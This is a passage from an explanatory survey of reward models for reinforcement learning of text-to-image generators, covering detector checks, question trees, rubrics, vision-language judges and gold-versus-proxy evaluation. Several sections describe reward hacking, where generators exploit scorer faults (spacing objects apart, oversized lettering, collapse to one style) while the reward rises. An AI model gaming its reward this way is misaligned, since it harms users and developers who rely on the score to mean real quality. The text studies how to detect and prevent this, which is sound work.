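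Take the prompt "a photo of four giraffes". An object detector called Mask2Former outlines each object it recognises and attaches a confidence between 0 and 1. The program normally keeps everything above 0.3, but for counting it requires 0.9, because the detector tends to report extra, doubtful objects when several of the same kind appear. Then it counts the giraffes. The benchmark gives 1 for exactly four and 0 for any other number. Liu and colleagues wanted their reward to separate near misses from bad ones, so they used

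$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\mathrm{drawn}} - N_{\mathrm{asked}}|}{N_{\mathrm{asked}}} .$$

If the prompt asks for four giraffes, an image with three or five earns a reward of 0.75, and one with two earns 0.5. Without this partial credit, all images with the wrong number would get the same reward, so a group made up only of such images would provide no training signal for GRPO.

To check a position, the program compares the centres of the two objects and requires a minimum distance between them. To check a colour, it cuts out the object, replaces the background with grey and uses CLIP to choose among the 11 colours. Liu and colleagues give part of the reward for the right objects and the rest for the right position or colour.

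Ghosh and colleagues compared the program's judgments with people's on 1,200 images. The program agreed with an annotator 83% of the time, while two annotators agreed 88% of the time. The detector can count overlapping objects of the same kind as one, and it does worse on clip art, which looks unlike the photographs it was trained on. A generator trained on this reward can therefore score higher by spacing its giraffes apart and making them look like photographs, even if the picture is duller.

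The check also covers only what the template specifies, so a giraffe with five legs still counts as a giraffe. In *Flow-GRPO*, separate measures of image quality stayed nearly constant during training on this reward, but Liu and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty.

Their text reward works on prompts of the form "A sign that says ...". A text-recognition program reads the letters in the image, and the reward depends on the edit distance $N_e$, the smallest number of letters one must insert, delete or replace to get the requested text:

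$$r = \max\!\Big(1 - \frac{N_e}{N_{\mathrm{asked}}},\ 0\Big),$$

where $N_{\mathrm{asked}}$ is now the number of characters requested. Suppose the sign should say GARDEN. An image with GARDN needs one edit and earns 0.83, and GRADEN needs two and earns 0.67. WARDEN also earns 0.83, although it is a different word. The formula takes no account of where the letters are or whether the lettering suits the scene, and a malformed letter costs nothing if the program still recognises it.

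### Splitting the prompt into questions

A detector that recognises 80 kinds of object cannot check for a cranberry bog or a watercolour style. *TIFA* (2023) and, later, *Arena-T2I Hard* check such prompts by asking questions about the image. A language model writes the questions and expected answers, and a second model answers the questions from the image. The *TIFA* benchmark has 25,000 questions for 4,000 prompts, or about six each. A developer can phrase every question so that "yes" means success, then use the share of "yes" answers as the reward.

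Some questions make sense only if the answer to another question is yes. Suppose a generator makes two images for the prompt "a giraffe in a red scarf beside a wooden fence". One shows a red scarf hanging on a wooden fence, with no giraffe. The other shows a giraffe in a blue scarf, far from the fence.

| Question | Scarf on fence | Giraffe in blue scarf |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a giraffe? | no | yes |
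| Is the giraffe wearing a scarf? | does not apply | yes |
| Is the giraffe's scarf red? | does not apply | no |
| Is there a fence? | yes | yes |
| Is the fence wooden? | yes | yes |
| Is the giraffe beside the fence? | does not apply | no |

If the model answers every question separately, it may well answer yes to the red scarf question and give the image without a giraffe 3 out of 6. A dependency rule prevents this by skipping any question whose precondition failed. The designer must still decide how to count the skipped questions. If they count as failures, the image without a giraffe gets 2 out of 6, or 0.33. If they are excluded, it gets 2 out of 3, or 0.67, the same score as the image with the giraffe. Leaving out the main subject then lowers the score very little, because most of the difficult questions are skipped. In the Arena recipe, Ban and colleagues arrange about 18 questions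 per prompt in a dependency tree.

The score also depends on how the answers are combined. GenEval 2 replaces the original GenEval's detector with questions, and *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports both the arithmetic and the geometric mean of the GenEval 2 scores. If three requirements score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.63 and the geometric mean is 0.43. The geometric mean rises less than the arithmetic mean when a generator improves only on the requirements it already meets well.

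Asking questions about an image is more flexible than using a detector, but the answers can still be wrong. *DynEval* (2026) shows images that *TIFA* scores differently from human raters, and others on which GenEval fails. These examples were chosen to present a rival evaluator, so they show that such errors occur but not how often.

### Writing a checklist for each prompt

Questions taken from the prompt don't cover what users expect but don't state, such as hands with five fingers. A rubric, which is a list of separate criteria for judging an image, can include both the prompt's requests and these unstated expectations.

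Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RubricRL*, use OpenAI's vision-language model o4-mini to write the rubric. The model receives the prompt and a list of aspects to consider, including object counts, colours, spatial relations, lettering, style and aesthetic quality, and proposes up to ten criteria. Feng and colleagues repeat this several times with the aspects in a different order, pool the proposals and have the model pick the ten most important. For every rollout, o4-mini then marks each criterion $y_i$ as 1 or 0, and the reward is the plain average:

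$$R = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} y_i .$$

The paper's abstract mentions weights that adapt to the prompt, but in this formula all ten criteria count equally, and only the choice of criteria depends on the prompt.

Feng and colleagues trained four generators with this reward and with six others. Two of the generators, Phi3 and Qwen2.5, are language models that build an image from a sequence of codes, while Qwen-Image and FLUX.1-dev use flow matching. The table gives their GenEval scores:

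| Generator | Before | HPSv2 | Best of the six other rewards | RubricRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3 | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.809 | 0.847 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.524 | 0.556 | 0.573 | 0.601 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.841 | 0.794 | 0.854 | 0.909 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.812 | 0.802 | 0.852 | 0.897 |

Training on the preference model HPSv2 made both flow-matching generators worse at drawing what the prompt asked for, while training on the rubric made them better. The size of the rubric's advantage is less certain because the rubric was tailored to the paper's two benchmarks, GenEval and DPG-Bench. The instructions for picking its ten criteria call for six or seven "GenEval-priority" criteria, with "DPG-priority" ones making up the rest. Even so, the rubric led the best other reward by only 0.3 to 1.2 points out of 100 on DPG-Bench, which uses longer prompts.

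Increasing the number of criteria per prompt from four to ten also raised Phi3's GenEval score from 0.787 to 0.847. Using twelve brought no further gain.

### Learning the rules and weights from votes

When all criteria count equally, a missing subject costs no more than a slightly wrong background. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, learn the weights from people's votes. They use a single list of general rules for every prompt, which they build as follows:

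1. They select 256 pairs of images from an existing set of votes, favouring varied prompts and clear winners.
2. Gemini-3-Flash, a vision-language model, receives each pair with the winner marked, explains why people might have preferred it, and turns the explanation into general rules.
3. A smaller vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, checks every image against every rule. Kao and colleagues record the probability $p_j$ that it assigns to the answer "yes" for rule $j$, which gives a score between 0 and 1.
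4. A logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the votes, and the 20 rules with the largest positive weights stay on the list.
5. Gemini examines 16 pairs that the current list ranks wrongly and proposes new rules. The cycle runs for ten rounds.

The reward for an image $x$ and prompt $c$ is a weighted sum, and the weights minimise a penalised version of the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$r(x,c) = \sum_j w_j\, p_j(x,c), \qquad \min_w\ \lambda \sum_j |w_j| \;-\; \sum_{i} \log \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_j\, \Delta p_j^{(i)}\Big).$$

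Here $\Delta p_j^{(i)}$ is the winner's score on rule $j$ minus the loser's, for pair $i$. (The paper prints the loss without the minus sign.) The first term penalizes every unit of weight, so a rule that barely improves the predictions gets a weight of exactly zero, which makes the regression sparse. Without the penalty, a regression with many rules and only 256 votes could fit chance patterns in the data.

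A rule about faces is useless for a prompt about a mountain. Kao and colleagues therefore instruct the model that checks the images, which they call the judge, to answer "yes" when a rule concerns something the prompt doesn't mention. Both images then pass, so the rule has little effect on the comparison.

The rules are in plain English, so anyone can read which preferences the reward learned from the votes. In the list learned from HPSv3's votes, the rule with the largest weight (1.52) is for realistic and sophisticated lighting. The rule for including every requested object has a weight of 0.50. Another rule, with a weight of 0.76, puts composition and atmosphere above "literal semantic accuracy, such as text fidelity or object counts" when the image looks much better overall. Suppose one image scores 0.9 for lighting and 0.2 for including all the objects, and another scores 0.6 and 0.9.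 On these two rules the first image leads by 1.52 × 0.3 − 0.50 × 0.7, or about 0.11, although it is probably missing a requested object. The list reflects the voters' preference for polished images, but a developer can see this and change the weight, which is much harder in a neural network.

Even with this taste built in, the rules made a better training signal than neural reward models trained on votes from the same sources. Kao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with *Flow-GRPO*'s method and tested it on short and long prompts from two benchmarks of instruction following:

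| Benchmark | Before | HPSv3 | Rules from HPSv3's votes | PickScore | Rules from PickScore's votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIIF, short | 65.3 | 68.8 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 70.8 |
| TIIF, long | 62.7 | 64.3 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 69.0 |
| UniGenBench++, short | 61.0 | 58.8 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 62.4 |
| UniGenBench++, long | 64.0 | 62.6 | 66.9 | 64.4 | 67.7 |

Most of the benefit seems to come from having explicit rules, rather than from learning how to weight them. AutoRule, an earlier method that weights its rules equally, came within a point of the new method in three of the four comparisons based on HPSv3's votes.

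Applying the rules takes 20 calls to the judge per image, or 480 for a group of 24 images. Kao and colleagues estimate that scoring an image this way takes about 3,400 times as much computation as scoring it with a CLIP-based model like PickScore.

### Writing the criteria, weights and scores in one pass

In August 2026, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRM*, combined a separate rubric for each prompt with unequal weights. Their model receives a prompt and two images. In a single answer it writes three to five criteria, gives each a weight $w_i$ so that the weights add up to 1, and scores both images from 0 to 4 on each criterion. The total for image $k$ is

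$$S(I_k) = \sum_i w_i\, s_i^{k} .$$

One of the paper's examples asks for a flooded cranberry bog in autumn with geese flying in a V. The model gave 30% of the weight to the requested content, 30% to realism, 20% to composition and 20% to logical consistency. One of the two images scored 4 on every criterion, for a total of 4.00. The other had no clear V and showed the flooded bog as odd horizontal stripes. It scored 2, 1, 1 and 0, for a total of 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0 = 1.10. One criterion covers the bog, the berries and the geese, although the instructions call for a single aspect in each criterion. A missing V can therefore remove only part of that criterion's 30% of the total.

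Kan and colleagues first gave Gemini 3.1 Pro about 32,000 pairs of images, told it which image people preferred in each pair, and had it write a rubric and scores to justify that choice. They discarded answers whose total scores favoured the other image. They then trained their own model, built on Qwen3.5 with 4 or 9 billion parameters, to imitate about 17,000 of the remaining answers.

The second stage uses GRPO to train the judge itself, so a rollout here is a set of scores for two images. The rubric stays fixed, and the reward compares the model's scores with Gemini's on each criterion:

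$$R = \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i \left(1 - \frac{|\Delta_i - \Delta_i^{\mathrm{ref}}|}{8}\right).$$

$\Delta_i$ is the first image's score minus the second's, and $\Delta_i^{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same difference in Gemini's scores. The factor $\phi_i$ is 1 if the model and Gemini score the same image higher or both give ties, 0.6 if only one gives a tie, and 0.1 if they score opposite images higher. If Gemini gave 4 and 2 and the model gives 2 and 3, the differences are 2 and −1. The bracket is 1 − 3/8, or 0.625, and the factor of 0.1 reduces it to 0.0625. The model loses most of the credit for that criterion even if its total score is higher for the right image.

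On MMRB2, a set of 1,000 pairs judged by experts, the larger model chose the preferred image 72.0% of the time, compared with 60.2% for HPSv3 and 74.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Imitation raised the untrained Qwen3.5 model's accuracy from 66.9% to 70.3%, and GRPO then raised it to 72.0%. When Kan and colleagues trained the same model to predict only the winner, without a rubric, it reached 66.4%, so writing out the criteria improved accuracy beyond training on the votes alone.

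These results are for RubricRM as a judge, and the paper does not train an image generator with it. Doing so would raise two problems. RubricRM writes a somewhat different rubric each time it receives the same prompt, so a total of 3.2 from one run isn't directly comparable with a total of 3.2 from another. It also handles only two images at a time, so comparing every pair in a group of 24 would take 276 comparisons.

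### Misread images, ties and literal compliance

Rubrics have an advantage with rare requirements, which decide few votes. A checklist written for a prompt about a cat with horns includes the horns every time. *RubricRL* and RubricRM have this advantage, but a fixed list like that of Kao and colleagues has much less of it, because its rules cover only what came up in 256 pairs.

Asking about the horns helps only if the judge can detect whether they are there. Feng and colleagues tested this by replacing o4-mini as the judge with open models of different sizes while training Phi3. The final GenEval score was 0.791 with a judge of 3 billion parameters, 0.812 with one of 32 billion and 0.847 with o4-mini. Training with the smallest judge did not improve counting. The generator drew the right number of objects 46% of the time both before and after, compared with 61% after training with o4-mini.

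Even o4-mini miscounted tangled bicycles and overlapping zebras. Weak generators produce more images like these, so the judge was least reliable for Qwen2.5, the weakest of the four. Qwen2.5 didn't improve at counting (25.0% before training and 24.7% after).

In a check by ten annotators, o4-mini's verdicts matched human ones 94.8% of the time. Each reward depends on ten verdicts, so if the errors were independent, all ten would be right for 59% of images. A single error changes the reward by 0.1, which may be the whole difference in reward between two images in a group.

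Ties are another difficulty. Ten yes-or-no criteria allow only 11 different scores, so a group of 24 images always contains ties. If every image passes the same nine criteria and fails the tenth, all the advantages are zero, and training can't correct the remaining fault. Ties are even more common without a rubric. When Kao and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B judge images one at a time without rules, it scored the preferred image higher in only 26.5% of the MMRB2 pairs. Counting each tie as half right raises the figure to 58.0%, so 63% of the pairs were tied.

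Using the probability of "yes" instead of the answer itself breaks most ties, since two images that both pass might score 0.97 and 0.91. But such a small difference may not reflect a real difference between the images. Feng and colleagues got better results on GenEval with yes-or-no scores (0.847) than with continuous ones (0.817), though they may have computed the continuous scores differently from Kao and colleagues.

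A checklist that covers only what the prompt names can also give full marks to a cluttered image that includes every item. Feng and colleagues counter this by reserving three or four of their ten criteria for visual quality and plausibility. Questions that penalise unrequested additions can lower the score for details the user might like, such as flowers beside an Impressionist country road, so Ban and colleagues apply them only to prompts that call for strict adherence.

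Human comparisons so far give little evidence that rubrics make images less appealing. Thirty graduate students chose among images from four versions of Kao and colleagues' generator and picked the version trained on the learned rules 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. However, the 600 votes cover only 20 prompts, and they partly measured faithfulness to the prompt, because the instructions encouraged the students to focus on whether each image contained the requested objects, attributes and layout.

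## Does a reward model judge better if it compares images or reasons first?

A vision-language model outputs text, so a developer must convert its judgement into a reward. The model can judge an image alone or against another image, and it can answer at once or write out its reasoning first. Comparing and reasoning can both make the judgement more accurate, but they also make it slower, which matters because training a generator takes a very large number of judgements.

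### From an answer to a number

The simplest method is to have a vision-language model write a score. UnifiedReward, introduced in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025), does this when it rates a single image, and it can also compare two images or judge videos. It is a fine-tuned version of LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. Its single-image scores are whole numbers, so many images tie. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* that these scores matched people's choices in 60.0% of ImageReward's test pairs, compared with 65.1% for ImageReward itself. They suspect the coarse scores are part of the reason, though ImageReward also had the advantage of training on votes from the same dataset.

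A developer can instead add an output layer that computes a continuous score from the network's internal state, as in HPSv3 and the Arena reward model.

The third method uses the probability of a particular answer. Before a language model writes a word, it computes a number $z$, called a logit, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and turns these logits into probabilities. The developer asks "Is this a good image of: ...?", inserts the prompt, and reads off the probability of "yes":

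$$r(x,c) = P(\text{yes}\mid x,c) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}} .$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, but a common variant includes only "yes" and "no", which simplifies the formula to $\sigma(z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}})$. Logits of 3 and 1 then give a reward of 0.88. *Uniworld-V2* (2025), a paper on image editing, applies the same idea to a scale from 0 to 5 by averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the model gives a score of 4 a probability of 60% for each of two images. For the first image, 3 has a probability of 30% and 5 has 10%, and for the second these are reversed. If the model wrote down its most likely score, both images would get a 4, but the averages are 3.8 and 4.2.

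Su and colleagues trained the same small model, Qwen3-2B, on ImageReward's votes in two ways, taking the score either from an added layer or from the probability of "yes". The "yes" version predicted people's choices about 2 percentage points less accurately. Part of the gap may come from their formula, which puts the two images' "yes" probabilities directly into the Bradley–Terry loss. Those probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the model can never predict a preference stronger than 73%, even when all voters agree on a pair.

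However, the "yes" version kept more of the original model's ability to understand images. Su and colleagues tested this by pairing an image with a correct and an incorrect caption and checking which caption scored higher. Qwen3-2B was right 85.4% of the time before training on votes, but only 78.4% after training with an added layer. Predicting votes on overall appeal rarely requires a network to track details such as which object is on the left.

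To fix this, Su and colleagues added 37,444 comparisons between two captions for the same image, such as "a black mug with red liquid" and "a red mug with black liquid". Because the image is the same, its attractiveness can't affect which caption should win. The reward model's accuracy on captions returned to 85.3%, and its accuracy on votes stayed at 66.3%. The effect on reinforcement learning was larger. When they used the improved reward model to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval accuracy reached 61.5% after 50 iterations. With the reward model trained on votes alone, GenEval accuracy fell from about 46% at iteration 10 to about 39% at iteration 50.

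### RewardDance and the size of the reward model

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDance*, use the "yes" probability to compare two images. Their reward model receives the prompt $c$, a reference image, the new image and an instruction $i$ that lists what to consider. It then answers whether the new image is better:

$$r(x) = P(\text{yes}\mid x_{\text{ref}}, x, c, i).$$

Before training, the generator makes up to 16 images for a prompt. The reward model compares them with each other, and the best become references. During training, each new image then needs only one comparison, with a reference. The generator learns through ReFL, which uses the gradient of the probability the reward model gives in that comparison.

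A team from ByteDance's Seed group built reward models with 1 to 26 billion parameters. Human raters then scored the trained generators' images for 240 prompts, on a scale up to 100, by whether they showed the key elements. Seedream 3.0 is ByteDance's own generator.

| Reward model | Accuracy on outside votes | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
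| 2 billion | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

Larger reward models generally produced better generators, but how they computed the reward mattered less. When an 8-billion-parameter reward model judged one image at a time, using its probability of answering "yes" as the reward, instead of the output of an added layer, raised FLUX.1-dev's score from 70.8 to 71.6 and Seedream's from 80.7 to 81.0. Adding the reference image raised the scores to 73.0 and 81.6. The paper gives no margin of error, and some of these differences are small for a test with 240 prompts.

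Wu and colleagues also say that their large reward models resist reward hacking. Their evidence is the variance of the reward over windows of 1,000 training iterations. The variance nearly vanished late in training with the models of 1 and 2 billion parameters but stayed high with the largest model. They interpret low variance as a sign that the generator has collapsed into making uniform, high-scoring images.

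But the variance of the reward doesn't directly measure the variety or quality of the images. It also falls when the probabilities approach their upper limit. If the logit for "yes" exceeds the logit for "no" by 5 for one image and by 7 for another, the rewards are 0.993 and 0.999, however different the images look. A reward model with larger random errors would also keep the variance high. Wu and colleagues also compare the variance of the "yes" probability with that of the score from an added layer. This comparison is even harder to interpret because the two kinds of score can have different scales.

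The human ratings are better evidence that the larger models gave useful rewards. The GenEval score, which was not part of the reward, also rose from 0.66 to 0.75 for FLUX.1-dev and from 0.69 to 0.79 for Seedream. Both tests measure whether the requested content is present, so a generator could score well on them even if its images had all become similar or oily. The same team built the reward models and ran the experiments, and the largest gains were on its own company's generator.

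### The cost of comparing, and the effect of order

Without a reference image, the judge can compare the images in a group with each other, and each image's share of wins can serve as its reward. Comparing every pair in a group of 8 takes 28 comparisons, while rating each image alone takes 8 ratings. UnifiedReward takes about 1 second to answer directly and 3 seconds to answer with a brief explanation. If a comparison takes as long as a rating and they run one at a time, 8 direct ratings take about 8 seconds and 28 comparisons with explanations take about 84.

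The result of a comparison can also depend on which image comes first. Bai and colleagues showed three vision-language models the same pairs of edited images from MMRB2 in both orders:

| Model | Average accuracy | Pairs where the winner changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.4% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.0% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.8% | 25.5% |

Accuracy alone does not show how often a model changes its answer when the order of the images is reversed. Qwen3.5-9B was right 51.3% of the time in one order and 51.5% in the other, yet it changed its answer on more than half of the pairs. When the answer changes, the model is right in one order and wrong in the other, so the pair always contributes 50% to the average. Without those pairs, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B are both about 71% accurate, so the larger model's advantage on this test came almost entirely from changing its answer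 less often.

Judging every pair in both orders and averaging the results removes the bias towards one position. If the "yes" probability implies a 0.8 chance that image A is better in one order but only 0.4 in the other, the average is 0.6, a weak preference for A. This doubles the number of comparisons, to 56 for a group of 8 images. Comparing each image with a single reference image takes far fewer, but the rewards then depend on the choice of reference. If all 8 images are clearly better than the reference, they all score near 1, and the reward hardly distinguishes between them.

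### Does written reasoning help?

In *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained UnifiedReward to reason before it answers. The new model, UnifiedReward-Think, gives each of two images a score out of 10 on several aspects, explains each score, and picks the image with the higher total. In one example, it compares two pictures of a boy eating ramen. The first gets 9, 8 and 9 points and the second gets 8, 7 and 7, so the first wins by 26 to 22.

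Wang and colleagues trained the model in three stages. It first imitated 5,000 examples of reasoning written by GPT-4o. They then had it judge a much larger set of comparisons and trained it further on its own reasoning wherever it had picked the right winner. In the third stage, they used the comparisons it got wrong for GRPO. The model wrote eight answers to each comparison, and each answer earned one point for the correct format and one for the right winner.

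The table shows accuracy on GenAI-Bench, a set of human comparisons, with ties left out:

| Version | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 70.9% | 77.2% |
| Trained with GRPO but no reasoning | 71.3% | 78.4% |
| Trained with reasoning, answers directly | 71.9% | 81.6% |
| Trained with reasoning, writes it out | 72.5% | 82.3% |

Writing out the reasoning added only 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points over a direct answer from the same model. For videos, most of the improvement came from the training and remained when the model answered directly. The reasoning version also had two more training stages than the version without reasoning, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

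UnifiedReward-Think learned only to compare images. When Su and colleagues used it to score single images, its scores matched people's choices in 53.6% of ImageReward's test pairs, less than the 57.1% for plain CLIP. Being good at comparing images evidently doesn't necessarily make a model good at scoring them individually.

Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reward Modeling*, tested reasoning at equal scoring cost. Their reward model for image editing has an added layer for scores and also learns to write explanations, using 200,000 critiques from GPT-5. After training, it computes the score without writing anything, so scoring takes as much computation as in a model that never saw the critiques. They varied only the text used in training:

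| Text used in training | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 65.2% |
| Short descriptions of the images | 82.3% | 67.1% |
| Critiques assigned to the wrong images | 68.3% | 59.2% |
| Critiques of the right images | 85.1% | 69.3% |

The low accuracy with mismatched critiques shows that adding text doesn't help unless its content is right. When Yang and colleagues trained an image editor with these reward models, the editor's score on one benchmark rose by 1.00 with the right critiques and by 0.82 with no text.

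*RewardDance* reports a similar result. Training its reward model to explain its answers raised Seedream's score from 81.6 to 83.6, even though the reward model answers "yes" or "no" before it explains. The explanation can therefore be skipped during reinforcement learning. In all three cases, training on reasoning helped even when the model wrote none while scoring.

None of these experiments tests whether written reasoning is the best use of extra computation at scoring time. In the 3 seconds UnifiedReward takes to give an explained answer, it could instead give three direct answers to different questions, or a larger model could give one. Written reasoning may also have benefits that accuracy doesn't measure. *RationalRewards* (2026) shows Qwen-Image's images getting worse as a conventional reward kept rising, but maintaining their quality as a reward from written critiques rose steadily.

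### Pairwise training for single scores

Bai and colleagues' Thinking Reward Model, published in October 2026, reasons in writing but judges one image at a time. For text-to-image generation, it typically writes 8 to 14 yes-or-no criteria for the prompt and image, checks each one, summarises the results, and gives a final score from 0 to 10. The instructions call for a score of 0 if the main subject is missing, and the model can take account of faults that its criteria missed, so the score isn't a plain average of the checks.

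The model started as Qwen3.5-9B. It first learned from about 20,000 generated images and 28,000 edited ones, for which another model had written criteria and scores and human experts had corrected them. The second stage used about 4,000 pairs of images. The model judged each image eight times without seeing the other one. With the scores rescaled, a judgement $y$ with score $s(y)$ then earned

$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s(y) - \mu^- > m \quad \text{(preferred image)}\\ 1 & \text{if } \mu^+ - s(y) > m \quad \text{(rejected image)}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

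where $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the average scores of the preferred and rejected images, and the margin $m$ is 0.05 for image generation. (A small bonus rewarded the correct format.) If the rejected image averages 0.62, a score of 0.68 for the preferred image earns 1 and a score of 0.65 earns nothing. A score of 0.95 earns no more than 0.68 does.

Accuracy on two sets of human comparisons rose at both stages:

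| Model | GenAI-T2I | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, scoring single images | 58.9% | 59.4% |
| After the first stage | 70.1% | 65.8% |
| After the second stage | 71.2% | 67.9% |
| HPSv3 | 70.8% | 60.2% |

These figures leave out pairs with tied scores, which favours the Thinking Reward Model because it ties on 12.2% of the GenAI-T2I pairs and 20.7% of the MMRB2 pairs. If each tie counts as half right, its accuracy is 68.4% on GenAI-T2I and 63.9% on MMRB2. HPSv3 computes continuous scores and should rarely tie, so it is probably more accurate than the Thinking Reward Model on GenAI-T2I and less accurate on MMRB2. RubricRM, which is also built on Qwen3.5 but takes both images as input at once, reached 72.0% on MMRB2. Seeing both images may explain some of its lead over the Thinking Reward Model, but the two models were also trained on different data.

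Bai and colleagues then used the model as the only reward for three generators, with *Flow-GRPO*'s method:

| Generator | GenEval | TIIF, short | TIIF, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 0.86 → 0.89 | 74.9 → 80.7 | 75.6 → 81.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.66 → 0.73 | 70.8 → 77.6 | 74.8 → 81.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.66 → 0.72 | 72.9 → 78.0 | 72.8 → 76.2 |

In an image-editing experiment that also bears on *RewardDance*'s argument about variance, keeping the rewards varied made little difference to the final result. After 300 training steps, the standard deviation of the rewards within a group had fallen by 14.9% with the Thinking Reward Model and by 50.5% with EditScore, a reward model eight times its size. The two trained editors still scored almost the same, with 4.52 and 4.51 on one benchmark and 8.33 and 8.31 on another.

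Writing a checklist for every image takes time, but much of the scoring can happen while the generator makes more images. Suppose there are eight batches, and each takes 6 seconds to generate and 4 seconds to score. Generating and scoring them in turn takes 80 seconds. If separate hardware scores each batch as soon as it is ready, the total is 52 seconds, although the scoring uses just as much computation.

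### WeLM-Image's four rewards

Tencent's WeChat Vision team combines several of these methods in *WeLM-Image* (2026), which describes an image generator for WeChat's consumer services. Separately trained vision-language models provide four rewards, for agreement with the prompt, aesthetics, lettering and naturalness.

To score agreement with the prompt, WeLM-Image has a separate model write a rubric before the generator makes any images, and the judge uses that rubric for every image in the group. The Thinking Reward Model writes its criteria after seeing each image. It can therefore add a criterion for a fault such as a malformed hand, but scores for the same prompt are less comparable because the criteria can differ between images. WeLM-Image can use its other rewards to penalize such faults.

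The judge sees all the group's images at once, so it can compare them without a separate call for every pair. It gives a verdict with evidence for each image on each criterion. The team says judging the images together makes small differences easier to see and reduces shifts in strictness between calls, but its description of the method includes no measurements of either effect. The order of the images could also affect the verdicts.

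The lettering reward depends on whether text belongs in the picture. If it doesn't, any visible text lowers the reward. If text is optional, only wrong, illegible or malformed text lowers it. The team trained a model to find missing strokes and other defects in Chinese characters and English letters, because open vision-language models often overlook them. The naturalness reward penalises signs of a synthetic image, such as plastic-looking skin or repeated fine patterns.

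For aesthetics, the team first trained a model to compare two images for the same prompt, using examples that included the winner, the visual evidence and scores for separate aspects. This model compared each image with several others, and the team combined the results into a single target score for the image. A second model then learned to predict that score from the image alone. With this step, called distillation, the comparisons are done before reinforcement learning begins. During training, 8 images need 8 quick evaluations instead of 28 comparisons.

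Using several opponents makes the target depend less on any one comparison, but the faster model still learns any bias that all the comparisons share.

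## How can one tell when a rising reward no longer means better images?

One way to tell is to score the images with a model that wasn't used in training, because the reward can rise both when the images improve and when the generator exploits a fault in the scorer. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the GenEval reward, once with a KL penalty and once without, and both versions reached 0.95. They then had both versions generate images for DrawBench, a set of varied prompts, and scored the images with DeQA, a separate model that rates image quality. The original generator scored 4.07, the version trained with the penalty 4.01, and the version trained without it 2.77.

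To detect when a rising reward no longer means better images, developers need a measure of quality that doesn't share the reward's faults. They score the images with other models, average the scores of several models, or ask people to compare images without telling them which generator made each one.

### A gold score made of other scores

Researchers call the reward used in training the proxy score, and the measurement they trust more the gold score. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, built a gold score from three models that were not used as rewards. They divide each model's score for the trained generator by its score for the original generator, marked here with a 0, and average the results:

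$$\text{gold} = \frac13\left(\frac{\text{HPSv2}}{\text{HPSv2}_0} + \frac{\text{ImageReward}}{\text{ImageReward}_0} + \frac{\text{UnifiedReward}}{\text{UnifiedReward}_0}\right).$$

After training on GenEval, HPSv2 had fallen from 0.293 to 0.236, ImageReward from 1.06 to 0.85 and UnifiedReward from 3.31 to 3.05. The three ratios are 0.81, 0.80 and 0.92, and their average is 0.84. The table shows this run and two others, all with *Flow-GRPO*'s method and no KL penalty:

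| Reward in training | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.63 | 0.58 | 21.5 | 1.00 |
| GenEval | 0.94 | 0.59 | 20.4 | 0.84 |
| Text accuracy | 0.52 | 0.94 | 20.8 | 0.88 |
| PickScore | 0.67 | 0.64 | 23.1 | 1.16 |

Wang and colleagues used PickScore alone as the gold score for the GenEval and text runs, and it showed the images getting worse during training. In the text run, the lettering gradually took up more of the picture, and the scene around it lost detail. The GenEval score of that run also fell, from 0.63 to 0.52, so a test of a different skill would have been a warning too.

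The PickScore run is more troubling because its gold score rose by 16%, yet Wang and colleagues found that the generator drew nearly the same face from different starting noise and gave people distorted bodies. Liu and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained on PickScore without a KL penalty. The images converged on a single style, even though a separate aesthetic score rose from 5.39 to 6.15 and ImageReward rose from 0.87 to 1.24. Liu and colleagues suspect that PickScore overlaps with the metrics they used to check it.

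The size of a change in the gold score also depends on where zero falls on ImageReward's scale, which is arbitrary, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size. Adding 1 to all of ImageReward's scores would not change how it ranks images, but it would change its ratio for the PickScore run from 1.40/1.06 to 2.40/2.06 and lower the gold score from 1.16 to 1.11. ImageReward accounts for about two thirds of the reported rise.

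### Why scorers can be wrong together

PickScore and HPSv2 are both built on CLIP, and the usual aesthetic score comes from a small network that takes CLIP's output as input. If the people who voted on the training images like saturated colours, or if CLIP's output barely changes when a hand has a sixth finger, several of these models will probably make the same mistake.

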